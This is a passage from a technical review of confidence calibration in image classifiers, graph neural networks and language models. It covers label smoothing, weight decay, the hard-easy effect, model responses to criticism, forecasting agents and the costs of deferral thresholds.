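Label smoothing alone could produce a gap nearly as large as ConvNeXt's. With ε = 0.1, 1,000 classes and 86.2% accuracy, the ideal solution under label smoothing is under-confident by 8.6 points on average, compared with 9.4 for ConvNeXt. The same calculation gives 8.4 points for the Swin network in the earlier survey, whose measured gap is 8.6.

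These matches are suggestive but may be coincidences, because real networks also overfit, which raises confidence. The same calculation gives 8.1 points for DeiT, whose actual gap was 6.4, and 7.9 for ConvMixer, whose actual gap was 16.4. Something else must have lowered ConvMixer's confidence.

Hekler and colleagues suggest three possible explanations but did not test them: the networks' design, the size and variety of the pretraining data, and training methods such as data augmentation. Separating their effects would require training many large networks that differ in one respect at a time, which was beyond the scope of the study.

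Training first on a larger collection of images probably doesn't cause under-confidence by itself. All three newer networks had this extra training, but so did ViT, which was over-confident. Learning to fill in hidden parts of images, a common first stage of training, probably isn't the whole explanation either. BEiT and EVA went through that stage, but ConvNeXt was under-confident without it.

The two surveys also differ on Swin and ConvNeXt. Ao and colleagues found Swin clearly under-confident and ConvNeXt nearly calibrated on average. Hekler and colleagues found ConvNeXt clearly under-confident and put Swin in the older group, which they describe as typically over-confident. The results probably differ because the surveys tested different trained versions. The ConvNeXt in Ao's survey was 83.5% accurate, nearly three points below the one in Hekler's. A network's design alone is therefore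 not enough to predict whether it will be over- or under-confident.

### Why harder images can improve calibration

Networks are often used on data that differ from their training data, which is called distribution shift. Their accuracy then usually falls more than their confidence, so they become more over-confident. Hekler and colleagues tested this on 97 variants of ImageNet. They made 95 of these by applying 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. The other two contain new photographs: ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images collected in the same way as the originals, and ImageNet-A has 7,500 images chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

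As expected, the older networks' ECE rose as the corruption became more severe. The newer networks' ECE fell, even though they made more mistakes.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two networks have the same accuracy on every set of images, and corruption lowers their confidence by the same amount. They differ only in their confidence on clean images:

| Images | Accuracy of both | Network A: confidence | Network A: gap | Network B: confidence | Network B: gap |
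|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85% | 76% | −9 points | 88% | +3 points |
| Mildly corrupted | 75% | 70% | −5 points | 82% | +7 points |
| Badly corrupted | 55% | 56% | +1 point | 68% | +13 points |

Corruption lowers both networks' accuracy by 30 points but their confidence by only 20, which shifts both 10 points towards over-confidence. Network A was under-confident by 9 points before the corruption, so its calibration error shrinks to 1 point. Network B was already over-confident by 3 points, so its error grows to 13. Someone who saw only these errors might wrongly conclude that Network A is much better at recognising when an image is hard.

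Hekler and colleagues give this explanation for their own results, and the ImageNet-V2 figures support it. ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older ones. If each network's error was mostly in one direction, the signed gaps rose in both groups, by roughly 2 to 4 points in the newer networks and 2 to 5 in the older ones. The small shift to ImageNet-V2 therefore affected both groups in much the same way, even though ECE improved only in the newer one.

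Cancellation is only part of the explanation. Across all the shifts, the reliability diagrams of the newer networks also moved less towards over-confidence than those of the older ones, an advantage that does not depend on a network's initial calibration. ConvNeXt stayed under-confident even under severe shifts, whereas other newer networks became roughly calibrated or slightly over-confident.

This kind of cancellation works only when the shift is the right size. The network is under-confident on clean images and will be over-confident if conditions become bad enough. Correcting the original under-confidence also removes the cancellation. After Hekler and colleagues raised EVA's confidence to suit clean images, its ECE on the most corrupted images was worse than without the correction.

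One should therefore test whether a network detects harder inputs by comparing the fall in its confidence with the fall in its accuracy. Neither a rise nor a fall in ECE after a shift shows whether it does.

### Medical images

The newer networks' behaviour on ImageNet did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT to four tasks:

- telling benign from malignant lesions in 780 breast ultrasound images
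- sorting 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions into seven types
- diagnosing eye disease from 109,309 retinal scans, with four classes
- detecting pneumonia in 5,586 chest X-rays of children

They started from networks trained on ImageNet and replaced the last layer with a new one for the medical classes. They trained that layer alone first, then the whole network, changing the early layers more slowly than the later ones. Hospitals and laboratories with little data often adapt networks this way.

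The newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated on ImageNet, whereas on the medical sets the more accurate networks were also better calibrated. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, had lower error rates and lower ECE than the two transformers on all four tasks, so the results divided by architecture rather than by generation.

The networks also responded differently to shift. When the researchers corrupted the skin images in 15 ways, ECE rose along with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the unusual behaviour on ImageNet came from training, especially extensive earlier training on similar images, rather than from the networks' design. This is the study's best evidence about causes, since the behaviour changed while the designs stayed the same. However, adapting a network changes its data, number of classes and training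 method at once, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered.

The published medical results give only ECE, which does not show whether a network is over-confident or under-confident. A clearly under-confident network should at first become better calibrated as corruption lowers its accuracy, as happened on ImageNet. The skin lesion networks' ECE rose instead, so they were probably not strongly under-confident. There is no such evidence for the other three tasks. The breast ultrasound results are also uncertain because a test set drawn from only 780 images is too small for a precise ECE.

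### Under-confidence in graph networks

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, with links between them. In Cora, a standard test set, the 2,708 nodes are research papers and the links are citations. The task is to assign each paper to one of seven subjects, using the words it contains and the papers it is linked to. A graph neural network represents each node as a list of numbers. In each layer, it combines a node's numbers with those of its neighbours, usually by some kind of averaging, and applies learned weights to the result. After two layers, the prediction for a paper can depend on every paper within two links of it.

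Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration*, were the first to check whether graph networks trained with only a few labels tended to be over-confident, as image networks were known to be. They tested two common designs on four citation datasets, the graph convolutional network (GCN), which weights neighbours by a fixed rule, and the graph attention network (GAT), which learns the weights. On every dataset, accuracy was higher than confidence in most bins, and many correct answers had low confidence.

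*The Final Layer Holds the Key* (2025) repeats the experiment and gives the size of the error. These are the results with 20 labelled nodes per class:

| Dataset | Classes | GCN accuracy | GCN ECE | GAT ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 81.5% | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| Citeseer | 6 | 71.7% | 12.5% | 15.3% |
| Pubmed | 3 | 79.5% | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| CoraFull | 70 | 62.0% | 19.9% | 21.2% |

The GCN was right 81.5% of the time on Cora, and its mean confidence was 68% if all of its calibration error there was under-confidence. This is surprising because the network had only 140 labelled papers to train on, and small training sets usually make networks over-confident. Increasing the labels to 60 per class lowered the GCN's ECE to 9.4% on Cora but raised it to 23.4% on CoraFull.

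### Which nodes have poor confidence

*What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to seven datasets, including graphs of products sold on Amazon and of scientists who write papers together. The graph neural networks were generally under-confident, by amounts that varied between datasets, but they were well calibrated on Coauthor Physics, a graph of physicists. An image network trained on CIFAR-10 for comparison was over-confident.

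The general tendency to under-confidence is the first of five factors that Hsu and colleagues identify. A second is that confidence varies more from node to node than it does from image to image, so one adjustment for all nodes may not suit them. The other three concern a node's position in the graph:

- Nodes that are in the training set, or directly linked to it, tend to be better calibrated than nodes further away.
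- Nodes with lower confidence than their neighbours tend to be worse calibrated.
- Nodes whose neighbours mostly have the same predicted class tend to be better calibrated.

They measure the last of these with the score log((a + 1) / (d + 1)), where a is the number of neighbours with the same predicted class and d is the number with a different one. A paper with five agreeing neighbours and one disagreeing neighbour scores log 3, or about 1.1. The score is zero when a and d are equal.

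These three findings are weaker than they look because of how the study measures the error of a single node. It sorts all nodes into bins by confidence and assigns each node the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in its bin. Two nodes with the same confidence therefore always get the same error, wherever they are in the graph. A larger average error among nodes far from the training set would show only that their confidences tend to fall in badly calibrated bins. It would not show that, of two nodes at 60% confidence, the more distant one is more likely to be right. Testing that would require grouping nodes by distance first, then comparing confidence with accuracy in each group. Because the measure uses absolute gaps, it also doesn't distinguish under-confidence from over-confidence.

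The factors are also correlations, so they describe where the problem occurs without explaining it. The 2025 study proposes a cause.

### Weight decay in the final layer

*The Final Layer Holds the Key* traces under-confidence in graph networks to the effect of weight decay on the last layer. Weight decay adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where λ controls the strength of the penalty.

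The last layer has one list of weights, w_k, for each class k. The logit for that class is the product w_k · h, where h is the node's list of numbers after the final round of averaging. Larger weights therefore produce larger logits and higher confidence. In each step of ordinary gradient descent, training on one node changes the weights as follows:

new w_k = (1 − rλ) w_k − r (q_k − y_k) h

Here r is the learning rate, q_k is the probability the network gives to class k, and y_k is 1 if k is the correct label and 0 otherwise. The second part of the formula comes from cross-entropy. It raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, which makes the network more confident about its training data.

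The first part comes from weight decay, which shrinks the weights of all classes by the same factor. This has the same effect on this part of the logits as dividing it by a temperature of 1 / (1 − rλ), which is always above 1, so weight decay lowers confidence at every step.

One step has a tiny effect. The study's settings for Cora were r = 0.015 and λ = 0.0005, which give a temperature of 1.0000075. Even 1,000 such steps would shrink the logits by less than 1%. The experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each change to the weights, so the formula describes them only roughly.

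What matters more is the point at which the two parts balance and training settles. If the loss is averaged over the training nodes, the last layer's weights then satisfy:

λ w_k = average of (y_k − q_k) h over the training nodes

The network's confidence has to stay below 100%, even on its training data, and a larger λ lowers it further. If the network gave every training node's label a probability of 100%, y_k − q_k would be zero for every node and class, so the last layer's weights would have to be zero too. But with zero weights, the layer would give every class the same probability, not 100% to the label.

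A simple case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are two equally common classes and the network can separate them perfectly. All nodes in one class have the same h, and nodes in the other class have its exact opposite. The confidence at which training settles depends on λ and on the length of h:

| Length of h | λ | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 93.4% |
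| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 98.0% |

Since every answer is correct, the network in the second row is under-confident by 6.6 points, and longer training would not help. Reducing λ to a fifth removes most of the gap.

This argument is not specific to graphs, so it does not by itself explain why graph networks are more under-confident than image networks. The length of h may be part of the reason. Averaging a node's numbers with those of dissimilar neighbours tends to cancel some of them out, which makes h shorter. The last layer then needs larger weights to reach the same confidence, and weight decay penalises large weights. This explanation would fit the finding that nodes with agreeing neighbours are better calibrated, but the study did not test it.

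In a two-layer network, a node more than two links away from every labelled paper in a class receives no information from those papers. The study proves that, if labelled papers lie closest to their own class's weights, a node less influenced by a class's labelled papers can end up further from that class's weights. Its logit for the correct class may then be smaller.

### How well the evidence supports this cause

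The most direct test changed only the weight decay in the last layer, and it showed that this layer strongly influences confidence. As the researchers lowered the weight decay in steps from 0.005, GCNs on all four citation datasets went from under-confident to confident, and their calibration improved. Lowering weight decay throughout the network improved calibration much less and reduced accuracy.

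The study's main result is less clear-cut, because the full method combines lower weight decay with a second step, applied after training, that moves each node's h slightly towards the weights of its predicted class. This second step would raise confidence whatever caused the error. The full method cut the GCN's ECE on Cora from 13.5% to 3.4%. Either step alone cut ECE from 12.5% to below 5% on Citeseer and from 19.9% to below 10% on CoraFull.

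The settings for Citeseer fit the theory poorly. The full method lowered the last layer's weight decay only from 0.0005 to 0.00045, which would raise confidence by about half a point in the two-class example, yet ECE on Citeseer fell by 9 points. Most of that improvement must have come from the second step or from something the theory does not cover. On CoraFull, however, the researchers reduced the last layer's weight decay to 0.000002, a large enough change to matter.

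Weight decay is thus a well-supported contributor to under-confidence in graph networks, but probably not the only one. It gives less reason than label smoothing does to treat under-confidence as a separate failure, because the same setting can contribute to either over-confidence or under-confidence. Guo and colleagues linked weaker weight decay to over-confidence in image networks, while in graph networks stronger weight decay goes with under-confidence.

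Graph networks provide a second example of errors that cancel under distribution shift. The researchers kept Cora's papers and labels but rewired the links at random, with probabilities that depended on each paper's group. The uncorrected GCN's ECE fell from 13.5% to 7.2% on Cora and from 12.5% to 10.0% on Citeseer. The researchers call this improvement largely an artifact, because accuracy had dropped sharply towards the network's already low confidence.

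### How general the pattern is

Many published ImageNet classifiers are under-confident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and common graph networks are under-confident on most of the datasets that researchers have tried. But this isn't true of modern networks in general. In the same surveys, ViT and most of the text classifiers were over-confident, and the newer image networks behaved differently after researchers adapted them to medical images.

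A larger survey also casts doubt on the idea that better accuracy now comes with worse calibration. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, examined 255 image classifiers, compared with six in the study by Hekler and colleagues. The 127 ImageNet networks among them showed no obvious trade-off between accuracy and calibration. These networks had many different designs, and some had first been trained on much larger datasets.

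The other 128 were versions of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with their captions. CLIP can classify a photograph without special training by comparing it with a short description of each class. Earlier work had found such networks unusually well calibrated, but Tu and colleagues found that this held mainly for versions trained on WIT, the collection of images and captions used in that work. Versions trained on 80 million images from another collection, LAION, were clearly worse calibrated than standard ImageNet networks. Further training on ImageNet made CLIP networks more accurate but generally worse calibrated, so this group did show a trade-off.

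The survey's plots show the size of the calibration error but not its direction, so they cannot show how many of the 255 networks are under-confident. The survey does support the view that training data and training method matter at least as much as design.

The older generalisation that accurate modern networks are systematically over-confident still appears in the 2026 paper by Tao and colleagues. It is wrong for the versions of ConvNeXt, Swin and DeiT described above. The opposite generalisation could also become outdated, since the newest of the six networks that Hekler and colleagues tested, EVA, dates from 2023, and a change in the usual training methods could reverse the direction again.

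## Language models: under-confident on easy questions, over-confident on hard ones

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, much as an image classifier gives one to every class. Unlike an image classifier, it can also say how sure it is when asked. Researchers therefore have two measures of its confidence, which can differ widely for the same answer.

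### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Token confidence comes from the model's probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, researchers take the probabilities the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the answer and rescale them to add up to 1. Many companies do not give outsiders access to these numbers. Stated confidence is the figure, such as "85%", that the model writes when asked how confident it is. The model generates that figure as text, so it may not match any probability inside the model.

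Karmakar and Chatterjee measured stated confidence and token confidence on the same answers from five small models. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, the models were right 16% to 29% of the time. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token confidence. On easier tests, neither measure was consistently better calibrated.

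Token confidence can also be higher than stated confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that it tended to be higher in the three models for which they could compare the two. They had asked the models to reason in writing before answering. Once the text contains "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to come next, whether or not C is correct.

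Training affects both token confidence and stated confidence. Instruction tuning, which is further training on how to respond to requests, turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after tuning. On a broad test of factual knowledge, the ECE of token confidence was 4% to 10% before tuning and 11% to 42% afterwards, when the models also used their usual chat format. Stated confidence was also less well calibrated after tuning.

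Models can also express confidence in words such as "likely", but they may not use these words as people do. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared models' use of 115 such expressions with the probabilities that people attach to them. Models often used "possible" for answers with considerably less uncertainty than people mean by it. A reader who takes the word in its usual sense would therefore underestimate the model's confidence.

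### Eleven models on easy and hard questions

The main evidence for under-confidence in language models concerns the confidence they state. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models released between 2024 and mid-2025, including GPT-4o and o3 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards. Overall, the models were over-confident, with a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%.

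The direction of the error depended on the questions. Averaging the published figures for the eleven models gives:

| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT English (reading passages) | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| LSAT (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | +25 points |

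Ten of the eleven models were under-confident on both SciQ and SAT English. The exception was the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, which was also the least accurate on both.

Results varied widely between models. On the LSAT puzzles, four models were right at least 95% of the time and the other seven less than half the time, so the same questions were easy for some models and hard for others. One of the four, o3, was right on 97% of the puzzles, but its mean confidence was only 82%. The other three had mean confidence of 97% or more and were slightly over-confident, so models are not always under-confident on easy questions.

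o3 hardly shows the overall pattern, since its errors were nearly all toward under-confidence. It was under-confident by 22 points on SAT English, 15 on both SciQ and the LSAT puzzles, and 3 on BoolQ. Its mean confidence was within two points of its accuracy on the other two question sets.

### LifeEval

SciQ and the LSAT puzzles differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so any of these could explain the switch between under-confidence and over-confidence. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Given a person's sex and current age, the model estimates their age at death, then gives the probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A wider range makes the same question easier.

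The test needs no actual deaths, because official US life tables give the exact chance that a guess is right. For a guess of age k and a range of r years, that chance is:

P = Σ S_i × q_i, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

Here S_i is the chance that a person of that sex and current age lives to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. With the 1-year range, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right, so they were over-confident by about 25 points. With the 20-year range, their mean confidence was 80.5% and their guesses had a 92.0% chance of being right, so they were under-confident by about 11 points.

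Michael and colleagues also measured how fast over-confidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as it should when questions get harder, and a slope of about 1 means it does not fall at all. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, and its mean confidence was 80% when its true chance of being right was 53%. The slope averaged 0.73 for six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

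The reasoning models may do better partly because they have memorised the figures. The researchers used a separate model to check the written reasoning, and it found strong evidence of specific life-table figures in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. But it found almost none in the answers from the two Claude reasoning models, whose slopes were still only 0.18 and 0.33. The hard-easy pattern remained when the researchers kept only answers without signs of memorised figures.

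### How random error produces the pattern

Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and found both under-confidence and over-confidence in the same data, depending on how they grouped the judgements. They explained this with a model in which random error is added to people's true judgements before they report them, so the effect does not require any tendency to doubt easy answers.

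An invented example shows how this works. A model answers 100 hard questions, each with a 60% chance of being right, and 100 easy ones, each with a 90% chance. It judges the difficulty correctly, but random error makes it state the wrong one of the two figures 30% of the time:

| Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 69% | 60% | +9 points |
| Easy questions | 81% | 90% | −9 points |
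| Answers stated at 60% | 60% | 69% | −9 points |
| Answers stated at 90% | 90% | 81% | +9 points |

The first two rows group the 200 answers by difficulty. They show that the model is under-confident on easy questions and that its confidence is too moderate. The last two rows group the same answers by stated confidence, as a reliability diagram does, and show that the model is over-confident when its confidence is high and that its confidence is too extreme. Over all 200 answers, the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero.

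Recalibrating the model makes the hard-easy effect larger. If every stated 60% became 69% and every 90% became 81%, the model would be perfectly calibrated at both levels. Its mean confidence would then be 73% on hard questions, where it would be over-confident by about 13 points, and 77% on easy ones, where it would be under-confident by about 13. A perfectly calibrated model therefore shows a hard-easy effect whenever it cannot fully tell easy questions from hard ones.

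Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, identified two further ways the effect can appear. One comes from the ends of the scale. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so when the right value is close to 100%, random errors can push confidence down much further than up.

The other comes from chance variation in measured accuracy. Suppose true accuracy and confidence are both 75% on each of four sets of questions. If luck produces scores of 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%, the two "easy" sets look under-confident by 5 points and the two "hard" ones over-confident by 5. When Juslin and colleagues controlled for this and for the ends of the scale in studies of people answering two-choice questions, the hard-easy effect almost disappeared.

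Harvey (1997) disagreed that random error explains away over-confidence, arguing that researchers who said so were using "over-confidence" to mean something different from what psychologists had set out to explain. Juslin and colleagues also allowed that the effect can be genuine. If confidence and accuracy are only loosely related across topics, people will be too confident on the topics where they do worst, and repeating the test will give the same result.

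### A defect of the model or of the grouping

Chance variation in the scores cannot explain much of the effect in language models. Luck would typically move a model's score by about 0.6 percentage points on the 995 SciQ questions, where accuracy is 96%, and by less than 2 points on the 173 SAT questions. It cannot affect the LifeEval results, because the accuracies there are exact probabilities. The limits of the confidence scale may account for part of the under-confidence at LifeEval's 20-year range, where the correct confidence is 92%.

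LifeEval also gives the models enough information to tell which questions are hard. Each prompt states the range, and a guess is obviously more likely to be right within 20 years than within one. A model whose confidence barely changes with the range is failing to use information it has. Michael and colleagues favour noisy confidence as the simplest explanation for the effect, and it may well describe what happens, but here the noise is a defect of the model.

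Sorting questions by how many of them the models got right changes the conclusion, but it is misleading in the same way as sorting by true label, because the groups depend partly on the results. By contrast, for someone who asks only school science questions, the model is under-confident, even if it is over-confident on average.

Lowering confidence across the board therefore reduces over-confidence on hard questions but causes under-confidence on easy ones. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tried to reduce over-confidence in three models by asking them how many of ten questions they could answer correctly, without having them answer. On expert-level physics, this cut the ECE of Llama 3 70B from 47.0% to 16.7%. On college biology, where the model was right 90% of the time, it raised ECE from 1.4% to 17.1%. Over-confidence can account for at most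 10 points of that 17.1%, because confidence cannot exceed 100%, so under-confidence must account for at least 7.

Random error thus causes both under-confidence on easy questions and over-confidence on hard ones, which is a reason not to treat them as separate failures. But a single temperature cannot correct both. The model has to get better at recognising which questions are hard, as the reasoning models did on LifeEval.

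### Losing confidence under criticism

Disagreement also lowers a model's confidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then showed it a second model's answer and accuracy, and asked again. The second model was fictional, so the researchers could choose whether it agreed or disagreed. They measured Gemma's token confidence after dividing the logits by 3.3 to calibrate it.

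The model should adjust its confidence by multiplying the odds, as with the two rain forecasters. If it is 80% confident in its first answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the new odds are 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 to 1, so its confidence in that answer should drop to 63%.

When the prompt hid the model's first answer, advice that disagreed with that answer lowered the model's confidence by 2.6 times the right amount on average. In the example, a fall that large would leave the model about 37% confident in its first answer, so it would switch to the other one. Advice that agreed with the model moved its confidence by only 1.1 times the right amount, so almost all of the overreaction was to disagreement.

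Even uninformative advice had this effect. An adviser that is right 50% of the time on a two-way choice is no better than chance, so the model should ignore it. But when such an adviser disagreed, the model changed its answer more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

After the model received advice that disagreed with its first answer, its confidence in that answer was 30 points below the ideal value. The researchers calculated the ideal value from the model's initial confidence and the advice. They call the shortfall under-confidence, but they did not measure the signed gap between the lowered confidence and how often the first answers were right.

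This under-confidence depended on hiding the model's first answer from it. When the model could see that answer, its confidence rose by about 21 points without any new information. That more than offset its overreaction to disagreement, so its confidence after opposing advice was 9 points above the ideal. It changed its answer after opposing advice in 39% of cases when the first answer was visible, compared with 85% when it was hidden.

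Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a similar boost when they presented identical answers as either the model's own or the user's. Stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answers were presented as the model's own. Chatbot users normally leave the model's earlier answers in the conversation, so net under-confidence after criticism may be less common than the hidden-answer result suggests.

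Kumaran and colleagues found the same overreaction to disagreement in GPT-4o and the larger Gemma 3 27B. They could not check OpenAI's o1-preview because its token probabilities were unavailable. All these models are now old, but the experiment shows that under-confidence can have its own cause. A model that gives too much weight to opposing advice and about the right weight to supporting advice will lose confidence it should have kept.

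### Reaching a conclusion and then discounting it

FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes another form of excessive doubt. FutureSearch builds forecasting agents, which are language models that search for evidence and then estimate the probability of an event. It audited an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found several cases where the agent worked out a conclusion and then gave it a low probability.

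One question, asked in October 2025, was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. The agent found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many, which gives 1.34 million. The agent called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and gave a probability of only 25%, but more than two million people voted.

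Some caution was reasonable, because a ratio of 1.18 would have missed the threshold. But the ratio could have been either higher or lower than expected, so this uncertainty justified moving the forecast towards 50%, and the agent moved it well past 50%. In another case, the agent described how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution and cited a precedent, but gave this only an 8% chance. The Council then adopted one in the way the agent had described. The agent also gave a 10% chance to confirmed direct contact between the US and Venezuelan governments, after noting that escalation creates pressure to talk.

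These forecasts are under-confident only relative to the agent's own reasoning. By the usual definition, an agent that gives an event an 8% chance is answering "no" with 92% confidence. That answer was wrong, so a set of such cases would count as over-confident. The error occurs when the agent converts its analysis into a probability, and a signed gap computed from the final forecasts would not reveal it.

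In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), the human experts found these cases by reviewing only 130 of the agent's 1,417 forecasts, drawn from the least accurate 5% and the 5% that did worst compared with a stronger forecaster. They considered most of even these forecasts good, but found serious reasoning errors in 24. Retreating to a more conservative estimate was one of several types of error, and the paper does not report how often it occurred.

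Reviewing only the worst forecasts favours those that gave low probabilities to events that happened. If 300 events each deserve a probability of 8%, about 24 of them will happen, and those 24 forecasts will look bad even though the probabilities were right. The forecasts for the other 276 events would never reach the reviewers. The comparison with a stronger forecaster partly guards against this, because that forecaster did not know the outcomes either, but we cannot tell from the audit how often the agent's caution was a mistake.

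Over all 1,417 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was fairly well calibrated. Its calibration score, the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, was 0.005, or a typical gap of about 7 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.012 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.010. Liptay and colleagues also report that the leading agents' calibration curves sagged, which suggests that events happened less often than the agents forecast. If the agents were generally reluctant to believe that things will happen, events would have happened more often than they forecast.

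### Newer models

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 is cautious, because it does not rely on a selection of the model's failures. The researchers asked fifteen models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and recorded their stated confidence. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books and facts the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 was under-confident on all four types.

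The better models were under-confident on the unknowable questions, an exception to the hard-easy pattern because these questions were the hardest by design. The models' stated confidence was 25%, the chance of guessing the right one of four options, but they were right more often than that. Some correct options may have been easier to guess than the question writer intended.

Other models were over-confident. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely over-confident on the spatial and book questions, and five of the fifteen models had a worse Brier score than someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence.

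In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, later in 2026, over-confidence was still a much larger error than under-confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions that required them to find evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, whether the evidence was easy to find or buried. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly over-confident when it was buried. The older models were most over-confident at accuracies well below 82%, so hard questions alone do not explain GPT-5.6 Sol's over-confidence.

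The gap was far larger on open problems in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures that it predicted it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 as unsuitable. On the remaining 87, the model's mean prediction was 61.7%, but it solved 9, or 10.3%. The predictions still helped to rank the problems, since the model solved 4 of the 17 to which it had given at least 75% and 5 of the other 70.

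The selection problem here is the reverse of the audit's. A model that picks conjectures because its estimates are high will tend to pick ones it has overestimated, and the study excludes any whose chances it underestimated and put below 50%. Selection probably widens the gap, but is unlikely to explain all 51 points. The model was also predicting whether it would find a solution, which is a different task from judging an answer it has already given.

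Results for the newest models often don't show whether the models were over-confident or under-confident. FutureSearch tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 2,015 yes-or-no forecasts between June and August 2026, and their Brier scores were 0.116 and 0.137. A Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, so Claude Opus 5's lower score does not show that it is better calibrated. Claude Opus 5 also made fewer forecasts with at least 98% certainty than most of the other models. That could be justified caution or under-confidence, depending on how often its slightly less certain forecasts came true.

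## What too little confidence costs in safety-critical use

Under-confidence does harm only when it changes what someone does. Many safety-critical systems act on an answer when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise defer, passing the case to a person or another system. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the idea of deferral to a 1957 paper by Chow on character recognition. The harm from under-confidence depends on how the threshold was set and what happens to the cases below it.

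### When to act and when to defer

Suppose that a review costs r, that acting on a wrong answer costs e, and that the reviewer always finds the right answer. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, acting on it costs (1 − p) × e on average, while deferring always costs r. The system should act when:

p ≥ 1 − r / e

If a review costs 1 and an error costs 20, the threshold is 0.95. The system does not know p, so it uses its confidence instead. This leads to a worse choice only when the two are on opposite sides of the threshold:

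| Confidence | Answers that are right | What the system does | Average cost | Cost of the better choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | Defers | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 97% | 90% | Acts | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 94% | 100% | Defers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 90% | Defers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 96% | 99% | Acts | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

A model that gives 90% confidence but is right 97% of the time defers, with an expected loss of 1, when acting would have had an expected loss of 0.6. A model that gives 97% confidence but is right 90% of the time acts, with an expected loss of 2, when deferring would have had a loss of 1. Confidence and accuracy differ by 7 points in both cases, but over-confidence adds 1 to the expected loss, while under-confidence adds 0.4.

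The size of the gap between confidence and true probability does not reliably indicate the loss. Under-confidence of 30 points causes no loss if the answers needed review anyway, while under-confidence of 6 points can waste an entire review. When confidence is on the wrong side of the threshold, the loss is e times the distance between the true probability and the threshold. With these costs, the loss per case is at most 1 for under-confidence and 19 for over-confidence.

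Under-confidence can still cause a greater total loss than over-confidence, because an accurate model has many right answers that it can defer needlessly. Suppose a deferral loses 1 point and an error loses 20, so the model defers whenever its confidence is below 95%. If 900 out of 1,000 cases have 90% confidence and 97% accuracy, the model defers them all and loses 900 points, which is 360 more than it would lose by answering. If the other 100 have 97% confidence and 90% accuracy, it answers them all and loses 200 points, which is 100 more than it would lose by deferring.

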